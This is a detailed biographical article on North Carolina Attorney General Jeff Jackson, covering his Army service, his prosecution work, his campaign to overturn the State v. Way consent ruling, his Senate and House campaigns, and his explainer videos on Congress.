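# Jeff Jackson: soldier, prosecutor, legislator and Attorney General of North Carolina

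## Who is Jeff Jackson, and what did he do before he held office?

Jeff Jackson is an American lawyer, Army National Guard officer and Democratic politician who has served as Attorney General of North Carolina since January 1, 2025. He was born in Miami on September 12, 1982, and went to high school in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Before becoming attorney general, he was an enlisted soldier in Afghanistan, a county prosecutor, a state senator and a one-term member of Congress. Many people outside the state know him from videos in which he speaks to the camera about how government works.

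Most of the dates below come from LegiList's *Jeff Jackson*, a short biography on a website about federal legislators. The date his current term ends comes from Ballotpedia's *Jeff Jackson*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of American elections.

| Dates | Post or event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Enlists in the US Army Reserve |
| 2004 | Bachelor's and master's degrees in philosophy, Emory University |
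| 2005–2006 | Serves in Afghanistan |
| 2009 | Law degree, University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill |
| 2011–2014 | Assistant district attorney, Gaston County |
| May 2014–end of 2022 | State senator for part of Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte |
| About 2015–2022 | Business litigator at the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson |
| January–December 2021 | Candidate for the US Senate |
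| January 3, 2023–December 31, 2024 | Member of the US House of Representatives |
| January 1, 2025–January 1, 2029 | Attorney General of North Carolina (current term) |

The attorney general, elected every four years, is the state's chief legal officer and heads its Department of Justice. According to the department's *The Attorney General*, its Civil Bureau advises and represents state agencies, while its Criminal Bureau defends convictions in all criminal appeals. Other divisions pursue consumer fraud, Medicaid fraud and pollution, and the department also runs the State Crime Lab and a training academy for local police. Locally elected district attorneys bring ordinary prosecutions, and the department usually takes over a case only when one of them asks.

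In an August 2024 interview, PBS NC's *Jeff Jackson, Democratic Candidate for NC Attorney General*, Jackson described the attorney general's job as being "the state's lawyer". He said the attorney general must defend the actions of the General Assembly, the state legislature, even when he personally disagrees with them, unless there is a clear constitutional problem. State law now forbids the attorney general from arguing in court that an act of the legislature is unconstitutional, which narrows that exception.

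Jackson's official biography on the National Association of Attorneys General website calls him North Carolina's 51st attorney general, while other lists make him the 52nd. The lists that reach 52 appear to start with Thomas McGuire, who took the colonial post in 1767, rather than with Waightstill Avery, who became the first attorney general of the independent state in 1777.

### Enlistment and Afghanistan

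Jackson was a junior majoring in philosophy at Emory University in Atlanta when he joined the Army Reserve. *Emory Magazine*, which printed his *E-mails home from Afghanistan* in 2006, dated his enlistment to almost exactly one year after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a more dramatic version, from Axios' *How Charlotte's favorite millennial politician dad decided to run for Senate* (2021), he saw the towers fall and drove to the recruiting office to enlist.

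The magazine's date is better supported. It was published much closer to the event, agrees with LegiList's 2002, and fits Jackson's statement to PBS NC in August 2024 that he was in his 22nd year in the military. He may have visited a recruiter in 2001 and signed a year later, but no source gives that account. He usually says he enlisted "after September 11th," which is true of either date.

He trained at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and became a specialist in psychological operations (PSYOP), the Army's work of influencing local people through talks, broadcasts and handouts. In late June 2005 he landed at Bagram air base in Afghanistan. From there his three-man team, attached to special forces, went to a very small outpost in the southeast. Before he left Bagram he had heard that the team's main job would be to hunt al Qaeda, which he called highly unusual for PSYOP. Most of the work he later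 described was closer to standard PSYOP.

By November, he was picking three or four unvisited villages from a wall map each week and giving their names and grid coordinates to the officer who scheduled missions. Infantry from the Texas National Guard secured each village. Then the team talked to elders and mullahs, sometimes for three or four hours, and handed out printed "Peace Papers" and radios, which ran on solar power because the region had no electricity.

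Jackson acknowledged that this might achieve little. In July he wrote that his team could meet people all day and still make only "a small dent in general sentiment," though he thought that sentiment already leaned toward the Americans. In late August the unit brought along a mullah who would say things that American PSYOP soldiers could not, such as that God wanted the villagers to fight the Taliban. The mullah preached for two hours to people waiting for free medical treatment, and they kissed his hand and pledged to fight. Jackson found their reaction remarkable but doubted their pledge.

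Mines had destroyed five of the outpost's vehicles, about one in eight, in the previous year. In July the outpost came under rocket attack for the first time in more than a year, and every rocket missed the compound. The attack in August was far more accurate. Most of the men were asleep on the roof because the generator had failed and there was no air conditioning. One rocket left a crater fifty feet from Jackson's hut. He manned a machine gun in basketball shorts and body armor while rounds landed inside the camp, but nobody there was hurt.

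His closest call was a road accident. On July 13, on the way to meet police officials and schoolteachers, his team chief drove too fast onto a narrow bridge and steered off its right side. Jackson was standing in the gun turret, in place of an absent teammate. The vehicle hit the embankment and rolled into the creek, and it would have crushed him if the machine gun and the team's loudspeaker had not dug into the creek bed and stopped the roll. He came away with a scraped chin and a gash on the shin. About twenty villagers lent the soldiers a tractor and a truck, tore down their own bridge to free the vehicle, and then invited everyone to lunch. Jackson handed out toothbrushes and soccer balls while he waited. He and his chief enjoyed wording the official report, which played down the crash and emphasized the impromptu PSYOP.

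Jackson (2007) retold the story in largely the same sentences in *Go Away!*, a mock travel piece for the magazine *The Skinny*, but with seven hours of digging instead of six and a feast instead of a lunch.

The team's work stopped for several weeks in the autumn, when the Army suspended all PSYOP in Afghanistan after soldiers from an infantry squad and a different PSYOP team burned the bodies of two Taliban fighters in front of a news crew. Jackson's team relied on three Afghan soldiers it had trained to do the same job. After some days of "cultural sensitivity briefings" at an airbase in Kandahar, he returned to the outpost and ran about a mission a day. He signed the email of November 28 as a newly promoted corporal.

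That signature contradicts Congress.wiki's *Jeff Jackson*, which says he was "commissioned" in the Army Reserve in 2002. A commission makes a soldier an officer, and a corporal is an enlisted soldier. Jackson told an interviewer for Charlotte Magazine's *Life Lessons* in 2016 that he went to Afghanistan as an enlisted man. He had not yet been to law school, so he did not deploy as a military lawyer, though he now belongs to the Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps, the Army's body of lawyers. Some reports also call him an Iraq veteran, but LegiList lists only one deployment, to Afghanistan in 2005 and 2006, and his official biography and his own summaries of his career mention no other.

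### Readers he did not know

*Emory Magazine* printed seven of the emails, which Jackson addressed to friends and family. In the third, on July 25, he wrote that he had had no idea so many people would be interested. Some readers had asked if they could share his updates, and he answered, "Forward away." His father told the magazine that friends had sent the emails on to an extended network of readers, and that a retired colonel who had served with Special Forces in Vietnam had written to thank him.

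Nobody counted these readers, and an alumni magazine has reasons to favor such a story, but Jackson's emails support it. He thanked people for their replies, promised to answer each of them within a few weeks, and in September gave permission to forward his updates again, joking about keeping them away from the major news outlets.

He had also begun to write for people who knew nothing about the place. At his father's suggestion, he described the camp and the region before getting to the week's events, and he broke the rest into short items to keep the length down. He explained how missions were scheduled and that the soldiers drove with the doors off because a mine blast might then throw them clear. He joked mostly about himself. His later videos, made for a far larger audience, are much the same in style.

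### Law school and the National Guard

After about a year in Afghanistan, Jackson came home and studied law at UNC with help from the G.I. Bill, which pays for veterans' education. He graduated in 2009.

It is unclear whether Jackson was in the Army Reserve or the National Guard when he deployed to Afghanistan. According to LegiList, he moved from the Reserve to the North Carolina Army National Guard in 2003, before the deployment. But *Emory Magazine* mentioned only the Reserve, and in July 2005 Jackson joked that his might be the best-armed "reservist team" in the history of warfare, though soldiers sometimes use "reservist" loosely for members of the Guard too.

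Jackson was commissioned as an officer sometime between November 2005, when he was a corporal, and June 2014, when Campaign Tracker (2014), a political blog, described him as a captain in the Guard. He was still a captain in December 2020, according to Axios' *Jeff Jackson is exploring a run for U.S. Senate* (2020). By May 2022 he was a major, according to the *Financial Disclosure Report* (2022) he filed with the Clerk of the House as a candidate for Congress. He is still a major, serving in the Guard's part of the JAG Corps, according to NewDEAL Leaders' *Jeff Jackson*.

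This is part-time service, normally one weekend a month and two weeks a year. Jeff Jackson's campaign reported in *Meet Jeff* (2024) that he drilled each month at an armory in Wake County, which includes the state capital, Raleigh. He has therefore served in the Guard alongside every civilian job he has had. When Ballotpedia asked him in 2024 whom he looked up to, he named platoon sergeants and company commanders rather than anyone famous. He added that the Army had also shown him plenty of ways not to lead.

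### Prosecutor in Gaston County

From 2011 to 2014 Jackson was an assistant district attorney in Gaston County, just west of Charlotte, under the elected district attorney, Locke Bell. Ellis (2022) wrote in *Could a Democrat represent Gaston County in Congress?*, a *Gaston Gazette* article, that he arrived fresh out of law school, but he had finished his degree about two years earlier. LegiList has an undated entry for private practice before the prosecutor's job, which may cover some of that time.

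According to his official biography, Jackson prosecuted first-degree murder and sex offense cases. VoteVets' *Jeff Jackson*, a profile from a veterans' political group, and State AG Report's *Spotlight* both state that he tried "more than one hundred cases," but the figure does not appear in his official biography or his campaign's *Meet Jeff*. Neither profile breaks the cases down by offense or gives the number of jury trials, and a hundred short hearings before a judge would be a very different record from a hundred jury trials. Jackson did appear before juries. When he opened his campaign for Congress in Gastonia in 2022, he told Ellis that many of his conversations with Gaston County juries were still with him.

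By his account, working as a prosecutor shaped Jackson's politics. He said in the Charlotte Magazine interview that very few of the people he met in court were truly evil, and that most had not finished high school, or had an untreated mental illness or a substance abuse problem. He concluded that thirty years of his best work as a prosecutor would do less for people than "passing one good bill." He also first encountered the state's law on sexual consent as a prosecutor, and later worked to change it.

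Jackson reached the state Senate through an unexpected vacancy. In March 2014, a defense attorney told him at the end of a day in court that the FBI had arrested Charlotte's mayor, Patrick Cannon. The city chose Dan Clodfelter, the state senator for Jackson's district, as its new mayor, and Clodfelter resigned his seat on April 8. In North Carolina, local leaders of the departing senator's party pick the replacement. Jackson won on the second round with votes from 25 of the 49 precinct leaders, according to *Jeff Jackson Replaces Clodfelter In The State Senate* (Shamma, 2014), a report for Charlotte's public radio station.

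Jackson had to give up his job as a prosecutor when he won the Senate seat. The Administrative Office of the Courts had at first told him he could do both, but four days before the vote an official told him he could not. The blog Campaign Tracker reported that the obstacle was Article 6, Section 9 of the state constitution, which limits holding more than one public office. The passage it quoted concerns people who hold posts under the United States or another government, so the uncertainty is understandable. Jackson said he had known the risk and decided to run anyway. A state senator then earned $13,951 a year, and even with his Guard pay his income fell by almost 75 percent.

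He worked in Charlotte as a business litigator for Womble Bond Dickinson, which accepted that he was often away in Raleigh. He had probably started by May 2015, because an amended *Financial Disclosure Report* (2025) lists that date beside the firm's retirement plan. The firm paid him $88,576 in 2021, about five times his salary as a senator, so private practice was his main source of income for most of his years in the legislature. He seems to have left in the spring of 2022, since the firm had paid him $36,906 by May 4 and, according to the amended report, $41,522 for the whole year.

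## What did he achieve as a state senator, and why did his US Senate campaign end?

The second-round totals Shamma reported for the party vote that put Jackson in the state Senate add up to 50, but only 49 precinct leaders voted. The totals were 25 for Jackson, 21 for former city councilman Billy Maddalon and four for former school board member Amelia Stinson-Wesley. If 50 people voted, Jackson had exactly half the votes rather than a majority. WCCB Charlotte's *Jeff Jackson Wins Vote To Replace Clodfelter In District 37* put the electorate at 50, but that probably includes Clodfelter, who had a vote and did not use it. Most likely, one of the losers' totals is one vote too high.

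Maddalon complained instead that Jackson had been third vice-chair of the county party until a few weeks earlier and knew the people who were voting. Shamma's report attributes to Jackson a remark that this was "old-school" politics, unfortunate but not dirty. The words are almost certainly Maddalon's, because the speaker goes on to describe starting far behind. Jackson did help one rival, Darryl Bonapart, who needed a second nomination to be considered. According to Axios, Jackson supplied it after an awkward silence.

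The Associated Press (2014) reported that he had no opponent that November. He won again in 2016, 2018 and 2020. The 2020 race was the closest, and he won it with about 55 percent of the vote. He was away at National Guard training late in that campaign, and his wife finished it for him.

### A Democrat in a Republican Senate

Republicans held 33 of the 50 seats when Jackson arrived, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *2013 Senate Demographics*. They could pass any bill without Democratic votes, and their leaders decided which bills got a hearing. A Democrat could file bills, offer amendments and make speeches, but to change the law he needed a Republican partner or had to get his proposal into someone else's bill. That applied to all four priorities Jackson had named on the day he was selected: higher teacher pay, private insurance coverage for autism, help for the solar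 industry, and an easier way for first-time, low-level offenders to clear their records.

In February 2015, Jackson was alone in the Senate chamber because winter weather had kept every other senator at home. He pretended to pass laws on Facebook and Twitter, using the hashtag #JustOneLegislator. He wrote that all votes were unanimous and that he had ended a filibuster on child care subsidies because he needed a drink of water, according to NPR's *Bad Weather Kept North Carolina Senators At Home*. BuzzFeed and Rachel Maddow's television show covered the posts, and Axios later traced much of his following to that day.

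The Civitas Institute, a conservative think tank in Raleigh, estimated that his joking wish list would immediately cost taxpayers roughly $2 billion, and noted that he had not proposed a way to pay for it. The institute's arithmetic is reasonably sound. Raising teacher pay to the national average came to $1.05 billion, early childhood programs to $400 million and reversing university cuts to $235 million. Film tax credits and a teaching scholarship program added about $66 million, and one year's share of the institute's ten-year estimate for expanding Medicaid brings the total to about $2 billion. For several other items, such as broadband and wind power, the institute was guessing.

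This is a fair criticism of the policies, since the state would have had to fund them. But it is a stricter standard than people usually apply to an afternoon of jokes, and the institute thought that some of the items, including a nonpartisan redistricting commission and a ban on puppy mills, would cost very little. Jackson gained an audience that day but passed no laws.

### State v. Way

The legal change most closely associated with Jackson concerns sexual consent. In 1979 the North Carolina Supreme Court ordered a new trial for Donnie Leon Way, whom a jury had convicted of rape. When the jurors asked during deliberations whether consent can be withdrawn, the trial judge told them that it can, and that continuing intercourse after that through force or the threat of force was rape. Copeland (1979) held in *State v. Way* that this was wrong, because a man was not guilty of rape if the penetration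 began with the woman's consent, though he might be guilty of another crime for what he did next.

The opinion is a few paragraphs long and contains almost no reasoning. The court also decided a question that neither side's evidence had raised. The state's evidence was that the woman never consented, and Way's was that she did and that he stopped when she complained of stomach pains.

The prosecutors' office in Gaston County had such a case while Jackson worked there, and concluded that it could not bring a rape charge. *In North Carolina you can't legally withdraw consent after sex begins* (Shugerman, 2017) describes another case, in which a woman said she had consented to sex with her estranged husband and begged him to stop when he became violent. Prosecutors first charged him with second-degree rape, then reduced the charge to misdemeanor assault because of the ruling. He received ten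 months in prison.

### Four bills that died

In March 2015, Jackson filed his first bill to undo the ruling with two Republican senators, Joyce Krawiec and Shirley Randleman, according to the UNC School of Government's *Revoke Consent for Intercourse* (2015). News reports give different numbers for the later bills, mainly because the numbers of his 2017 and 2019 bills differ by one digit and the law that finally passed was a separate bill.

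| Filed | Bill | Introduced by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Senate Bill 505 | Jackson, Krawiec, Randleman | Died in committee |
| March 2017 | Senate Bill 553 | Jackson | Died in committee |
| May 2018 | Senate Bill 801 | Jackson | Died in committee |
| April 2019 | Senate Bill 563 | Jackson, Danny Britt (Republican) | Died in committee |
| March 2019 | Senate Bill 199 | Britt, Kathy Harrington (Republican), Jay Chaudhuri (Democrat) | Became law in November 2019 |

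Jackson filed no bill on the subject in 2016, so Shugerman's statement that he had introduced it every year since 2015 is wrong. The first two bills covered only vaginal intercourse, while the later two covered any sexual act and so also protected men.

All four went to the Senate's rules committee and stayed there. In 2017 a newspaper article on the subject spread nationally with two days left in the session, and by its end more than 43,000 people had signed in support of the bill, according to WSOC-TV. Republicans told Jackson they would like to act but had run out of time.

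In 2018 Jackson told WFAE, Charlotte's public radio station, that the leadership was probably skittish about the bill on revoking consent. He said the words "rape" and "sex" made it look controversial at a glance, especially after the uproar over House Bill 2, the state's 2016 law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. But a year later, in WFAE's *Revoking Consent Bill Dies Again In NC*, he said, "This is purposeful," and blamed a handful of very conservative senators who could kill the bill privately without having to vote against it. Natasha Marcus, a Democratic co-sponsor, thought the majority did not want to give her party a win. The station contacted every member of the committee, but no Republican on it would explain. The Republican Speaker of the House, Tim Moore, said he supported the bill.

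Britt offered a more awkward explanation. "Oftentimes, it's not the subject, it's who's running the bill," he told Carolina Public Press, a nonprofit news service, adding that it also mattered how a sponsor explained a bill and approached people. He did not name Jackson, but his remark and Marcus's both fit what happened next, when the same idea passed in a Republican-led package. Jackson's theory is harder to test, because opponents who were ashamed to vote no in public would also have voted yes in the end.

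### How the change passed

Senate Bill 199 began as a bill about child sexual abuse. The House rewrote it in July 2019, and on August 6 the Senate rejected the House's version by 38 votes to none. Jackson was one of the 38, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #531* (2019). Rejecting the other chamber's changes is how a bill gets to a conference committee, where members of both chambers negotiate a final text, so this was not a vote against reform. The final text included a right to revoke consent. It passed the Senate 49–0 and the House 108–0 on October 31, according to LegiScan's *NC S199* (2019), and Governor Roy Cooper signed it a week later. Jackson had predicted in 2017 that the right to revoke consent would pass unanimously if it ever came to a vote.

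Many other people had worked on it. Attorney General Josh Stein's office drafted the child abuse provisions. The Daily Tar Heel's *North Carolina becomes last state in the U.S. to allow withdrawal* (2019) recounts that Representative Chaz Beasley wrote the sections on drugged drinks and incapacitated victims after hearing from Leah McGuirk, a student who had collapsed in a Charlotte bar and learned from the police that drugging her drink was not in itself a crime. District attorneys of both parties had complained about the old precedents, and Carolina Public Press and its partners had published a series on them that spring. The North Carolina Coalition Against Sexual Assault had sought to overturn *Way* for twenty years, far longer than Jackson. Its staff attorney, Skye David, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Chapelboro that bipartisan support and lawmakers who had listened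 to survivors made the difference in 2019.

Jackson contributed by repeatedly filing the bill and making the ruling notorious. Three other senators introduced Senate Bill 199, and Jackson credited the women who had told him their stories.

The law is also narrower than what Jackson had proposed. Rape in North Carolina normally requires both force and an act against the other person's will. Each of his four bills would have treated continuing after consent was withdrawn as meeting both requirements. The 2019 law changes only the second. An act is now against someone's will if it continues after that person has revoked consent in a way that a reasonable person would recognize. Prosecutors must still prove force separately, as John Rubin, a professor at the UNC School of Government, explained in *"No" Will Mean "No" in North Carolina*. The state's courts have held that a nonconsensual act is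 not enough by itself to show force. Rubin could not say whether the law would lead to many more prosecutions.

### Was North Carolina the only state?

Jackson's most quotable argument was that North Carolina was the only state "where no doesn't really mean no." Many news reports repeated some version of it as fact. When CNN (2019) asked about it, he said more carefully that some states do not address the question in their laws, but that North Carolina was the only one that "affirmatively limits consent in this way."

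In *Whether "No" Means "No" in North Carolina* (2017), Rubin found no other court that still took the position in *Way*. A California appeals court had once agreed, but the state's supreme court overruled that decision in 2003, and courts in Alaska, Connecticut, Kansas, Maryland and South Dakota had also rejected it. According to Shugerman, at least nine states explicitly recognized a right to withdraw consent.

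Rubin was much less sure that *Way* was still the law in North Carolina, and called the question unsettled. The trial judge had told the jury that continuing by force was rape, but the supreme court omitted the mention of force when it restated his instruction. Read narrowly, the decision might mean only that continuing without force is not rape, which was the law in many places. The legislature had also rewritten the rape statutes a few months after the decision, dropping old language about virtue and virginity. A modern court might also have refused to follow *Way*.

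So the broad slogan overstated the law, as did Jackson's 2017 claim that a man had "no legal obligation" to stop when a woman told him to. Even in *Way* the court left room for other charges, and the estranged husband went to prison on one. But Jackson was right about the ruling's practical effect. No later court had tested it, and prosecutors treated it as binding, so a good argument that the precedent was weak would have been little help to a woman whose case never reached a jury. Britt, a former prosecutor, told Carolina Public Press that he had had multiple cases of this kind.

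### The windowless basement

Jackson first considered running for the US Senate in 2019, when the Republican Thom Tillis was up for re-election. He met Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats, and proposed a campaign of town halls across the state. By Jackson's account, Schumer replied "Wrong answer," and said he wanted Jackson to spend the next 16 months in a "windowless basement" raising money, 80 percent of which would go to negative ads about Tillis.

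The story comes from a talk Jackson gave at UNC Charlotte that September. Hot Air's *Chuck Schumer's 'windowless basement' strategy for winning back the Senate* (2020) relates that *National Review*, a conservative magazine, obtained a recording. The recording is good evidence that Jackson told the story, but it is not independent evidence of what Schumer said, and the story flatters Jackson. Jackson decided he could not win without Schumer's support and stayed out. The party's leaders backed Cal Cunningham. Jackson mocked Cunningham in the same talk for never holding a public event, then endorsed him, according to the Civitas Institute. Cunningham lost narrowly in 2020 after news broke of a sexting scandal.

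### A hundred counties

The state's other Senate seat was open in 2022, and in January 2021 Jackson announced that he would run for it with the campaign he had described to Schumer. Some of his advisers thought it foolish to visit all 100 counties. He started on May 22 and held his hundredth town hall a hundred days later, according to his campaign's *Jeff Jackson Completes 100 County Tour*. The campaign counted 500 people in Mecklenburg County, his home, and a little over 60 at the last stop, in Fayetteville. It also reported contacting nearly half a million voters and compared that figure with the 482,000 people who voted in the 2014 Democratic primary, though contacting voters does not mean winning their support.

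By the middle of 2021, Jackson had raised more than $2 million from over 11,000 donors, according to his campaign's *Jeff Jackson Leads Democratic Field in Cash On Hand*. The median contribution was $15, but the average donor gave roughly $180 in total, so many people must have given repeatedly, or a few gave far more. He had spent more than half of the money and had $864,773 left.

Cheri Beasley had entered the race in April. The first Black woman to serve as the state's chief justice, she had already run statewide, winning a supreme court seat in 2014 and narrowly losing in 2020. In the third quarter of 2021 she raised $1.5 million to Jackson's $900,000, according to PoliticsNC's *Notes on the #NCSEN Democrats* (2021), and almost caught up with his total despite starting a quarter later. Michael Bitzer, a political scientist at Catawba College, took this as evidence that she was the frontrunner.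 Harvey Gantt, who had nearly become the state's first Black senator in 1990, endorsed her, as did G.K. Butterfield and David Price, the state's longest-serving Democrats in the US House.

### Why he withdrew

On December 16, 2021, Jackson left the race and endorsed Beasley. "A costly and divisive primary will sink this whole thing," he said in a video, while Republicans were already spending millions on their own bitter primary. He also acknowledged in the video that Beasley was consistently ahead in the polls (Robertson, 2021, *Jackson ends Senate bid, endorses Beasley*).

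He was blunter in Axios' *The last days of Jeff Jackson's campaign for Senate*. His advisers had told him he could only come back by attacking Beasley. He refused because, he said, she had a record of exemplary public service and it would not have been honest to suggest otherwise.

Black voters make up a large part of the Democratic primary electorate in North Carolina, and the party had a history of backing white candidates over Black ones for statewide office. *North Carolina Dems brace for a messy Senate primary* (Arkin, 2021) described this source of tension before Beasley entered the race. Ray McKinnon, a Charlotte pastor and a friend of Jackson's, supported her partly because there were no Black women in the Senate, which Jackson told Axios was fair. But the Republican consultant Larry Shaheen pointed out, in a Politico article quoted by Election Law Blog, that this time the establishment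 was backing the Black candidate over a white outsider.

WFAE's commentary *In North Carolina, a concession to politics* (2021) described the Senate race as one Jackson could win. That was possible with the primary still five months away, but he was behind in polls and fundraising, was short of endorsements, and had ruled out the one method his advisers thought might work. His appeal for unity may well have been sincere, but it is hard to believe he would have made it if he had been leading.

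His withdrawal helped Beasley. Donors no longer had to choose between them, and she had $3.28 million in the bank at the end of April 2022, which PolitiFact attributed partly to the lack of serious competition. She won the nomination easily but lost to Republican Ted Budd in November by about three percentage points.

He had told Axios that he would spend 2022 at home with his children and would not seek re-election to the state Senate, but by May he was running for the US House.

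## How did he use video to explain Congress, and what did it gain and cost him?

Jackson entered another race after a three-judge panel redrew the state's congressional districts in February 2022, for that year's elections only. The new 14th district took in southern Mecklenburg County and eastern Gaston County, where he had been a prosecutor. He announced his candidacy on February 25, won 86 percent of the Democratic primary vote, and beat Republican Pat Harrigan in November by 57.7 percent to 42.3. According to The Independent's *Lawmaker's explanation of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse goes viral*, he was the first white Democrat in 70 years to represent a significant part of Charlotte.

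Republicans won a narrow majority in the House that year, so Jackson was in the minority again. He joined the Science, Space, and Technology Committee and the Armed Services Committee. Armed Services was an unusual assignment for a first-year member, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How 'Congressman Nobody' got 2.2 million users on TikTok*.

### One term in the minority

Less than a month after Jackson took office, the House voted on his amendment to a Republican bill on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. According to the summary in Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 72 to House Bill 21*, the amendment would have let the energy secretary delay a release that would harm national security. It failed 210 to 220.

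In August 2024 Jackson introduced the No Gratuities for Governing Act. LegiPlex's *Jeff Jackson 2023-2024 Regular Session* lists him as its primary sponsor. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court had overturned the conviction of James Snyder, a former mayor of Portage, Indiana, who took $13,000 from a contractor after awarding it $1.1 million in city business. The court held that the federal law on corruption by state and local officials did not clearly cover rewards given after an official act. Jackson's bill would have made the law cover such rewards, as Transparency International U.S.'s *New Bipartisan Bill Would Restore Anti-Corruption Law After U.S. Supreme Court Decision* (2024) explained. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, joined him on the bill.

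Jackson told the House that the justices had "legalized, in effect, a certain kind of bribery," according to the Congressional Record's *Closing the Bribery Loophole* (2024). That was too broad, because state and local prosecutors could still bring such cases under their own laws, and a separate federal law still barred gratuities to federal officials. His bill did not become law. In June 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Propose Ban on Officials from Taking Tips for Services* (2025) reported that two other House members were about to introduce a similar one.

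Jackson's videos reached far more people than his bills did. Bill Sponsor's page on him features five laws he co-sponsored and none he introduced. Two of the five named post offices and one awarded a medal. The most important, the Social Security Fairness Act, raised benefits for many retired public workers, but it had more than 300 co-sponsors, so his co-sponsorship is weak evidence of his influence. First-term members of the minority party rarely accomplish much more in legislation.

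### How he made them

Jackson had been explaining his work online since he joined the state Senate. He told The Christian Science Monitor that he was a "young, broke politician" at the time, with no other way to reach his constituents. He barely knew what TikTok was until a staff member suggested adding it to his other accounts.

He started with videos about arriving in Washington. One from December 2022 on what happens after a person wins a seat in Congress drew 2.7 million views, one on the strange process of getting an office drew 2.2 million, and one on the fight over the speakership drew 3 million, according to *NC's Jeff Jackson offers a real look inside Congress* (Masten, 2023). Jackson told Masten that "being a halfway sensible person" and using a normal tone of voice had proved compelling.

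The videos also took a lot of work. Jackson wrote a script and filmed himself with a Sony camera because he thought phones weren't good enough. He used a separate microphone and tested the lighting on his children. He learned editing from YouTube and did all of it himself in Adobe Premiere, a professional program. By June 2023 he was studying color grading. When colleagues who wanted a similar following asked how long a video took, he told them many, many hours.

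Jackson posted only 16 videos in roughly the first four months of 2023, according to Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication. They covered subjects such as Ukraine, Taiwan and the speakership. He rarely mentioned his party in them and did not attack opponents by name. He also posted each one to Reddit, in every forum his constituents might visit.

### The bank video

Jackson's most watched video describes an emergency Zoom call for members of Congress after Silicon Valley Bank, which served many start-ups, failed on Friday, March 10, 2023. The Treasury gave them 15 minutes' notice of the call on Sunday evening. Jackson filmed the two-and-a-half-minute video in a dark room at about 2 a.m. on Monday.

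He opened by giving the time and promising to bring viewers up to speed on the many headlines they were probably seeing. The parts of the video that Pirate Wires quoted closely match an email he sent to constituents that morning, which the Lincoln Herald's *Update on Bank Failures* (2023) printed in full. The email begins with the Zoom call, where several hundred members of Congress had to be reminded to mute themselves.

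Then Jackson explained the failure. The bank had lost a lot of money, and its frightened depositors rushed to withdraw theirs. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, closed it. But the insurance covers only up to $250,000, and many customers had more than that in the bank. Their uncertainty spread to customers of other regional banks, who began moving money to bigger ones. A New York bank failed on Sunday.

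He then explained that the government would make all depositors at both banks whole, using a fund that banks pay into, while shareholders and bondholders would get nothing. He repeated the Treasury's reason, that it wanted to stop the panic before it became expensive. He said he welcomed the coming argument about regulation. He ended by telling viewers they could be angry about all of it so long as they knew their deposits were safe.

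Most of this was accurate. Michigan Public (2023) confirmed that all Silicon Valley Bank customers would have full access to their money, insured or not. The bank's collapse was the second-largest bank failure in American history at the time. The claim about taxpayers was also correct, because the FDIC later recovered the cost of covering the uninsured deposits through a special charge on larger banks.

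One of three weak points is his claim in the email that the "vast majority of customers" had more than $250,000 in the bank. More than 90 percent of the money was above the limit, but that doesn't show that most customers were, because a large number of small accounts can hold a small share of the money.

The email also left out half of the rescue. Fortune (2023) reported that the Federal Reserve was setting up an emergency program to lend to banks so that they could pay withdrawals without selling assets. The program was for banks that had not failed, and the Treasury put up $25 billion to cover possible losses on it. A viewer who heard only that banks were paying would not have known about the Treasury's commitment.

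The last weak point is the reassurance. Jackson wrote that "your deposits at your bank are safe" because the federal government had decided they would be. This was true for anyone with less than $250,000, because ordinary deposit insurance covered them. But the government had promised to cover larger balances only at the two failed banks. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told senators that it would do the same elsewhere only if officials judged that a failure threatened the whole system. First Republic, an even larger bank, failed on May 1, though its depositors lost nothing because JPMorgan Chase took over their accounts. Jackson was simplifying to calm people during a bank run, which is defensible, but he presented protection for larger balances at other banks as already decided when he could only hope for it.

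He said little about why the bank had lost money. Soon afterward, he explained on CNN that its losses were on bonds, mainly mortgage-backed securities. He said looser rules for regional banks were probably a major factor, though nobody could ever be certain. He also criticized Republicans who blamed the failure on the bank being "woke," according to his press release *ICYMI*. He made none of these points in the email, where he praised members of both parties for taking the call seriously.

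The reported view count rose from more than 25 million in that release to 28.4 million in a post by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. An August 2025 *New York Times* article, which WelcomeStack, a newsletter for centrist Democrats, quoted at length, put it at more than 30 million. TikTok counts a view each time a video starts, including repeats, so fewer people watched to the end. Cato pointed out that Franklin Roosevelt's first fireside chat, almost exactly 90 years earlier, was also about a bank run. Jackson had noticed the parallel, and joked to a viewer that he should have mentioned having nothing to fear but fear itself.

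### Does attention require outrage?

Jackson told *The Christian Science Monitor* that many politicians and journalists treat outrage as basically the only way to get attention, and said, "I can prove to them that that is false." Two years later, he told the *Times* he thought his approach worked because people had been living on cotton candy and were ready for broccoli.

He also claimed, in a widely watched video, that the angriest voices in Congress were "mostly faking it." He had seen colleagues who shouted on television become calm and reasonable once a committee closed its doors to the press. Before he ran for Congress, he could name 38 of 435 members. From that sample he guessed that about a third of members belonged to what he called "Team Outrage." After a few months in office, he put the share below 10 percent. CNN interviewed him about the video on April 20, 2023, according to Vote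 Smart's list of his appearances.

He named no one in the video, so nobody could check the charge against a particular person. A member who behaves as he described may still be sincerely angry about an issue and keep quiet in a meeting because shouting there would achieve nothing.

Newsmax, a conservative television channel, itself named the Republicans Matt Gaetz, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Lauren Boebert and defended them. It mocked Jackson as "Congressman Nobody" and called his posts boring. According to The Christian Science Monitor, its hosts also implied that a calm man can have a political agenda like anyone else.

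They were right about that. LegiPlex lists Jackson as a co-sponsor of measures to make polluters pay into a climate fund, limit money in elections and recognize the Equal Rights Amendment, all standard Democratic causes. Someone who had only seen his videos might not have guessed that he supported any of them. Choosing which subjects to explain is also political. But the criticism does not refute his main claim, which was about how to get people's attention, and he had never promised to be neutral.

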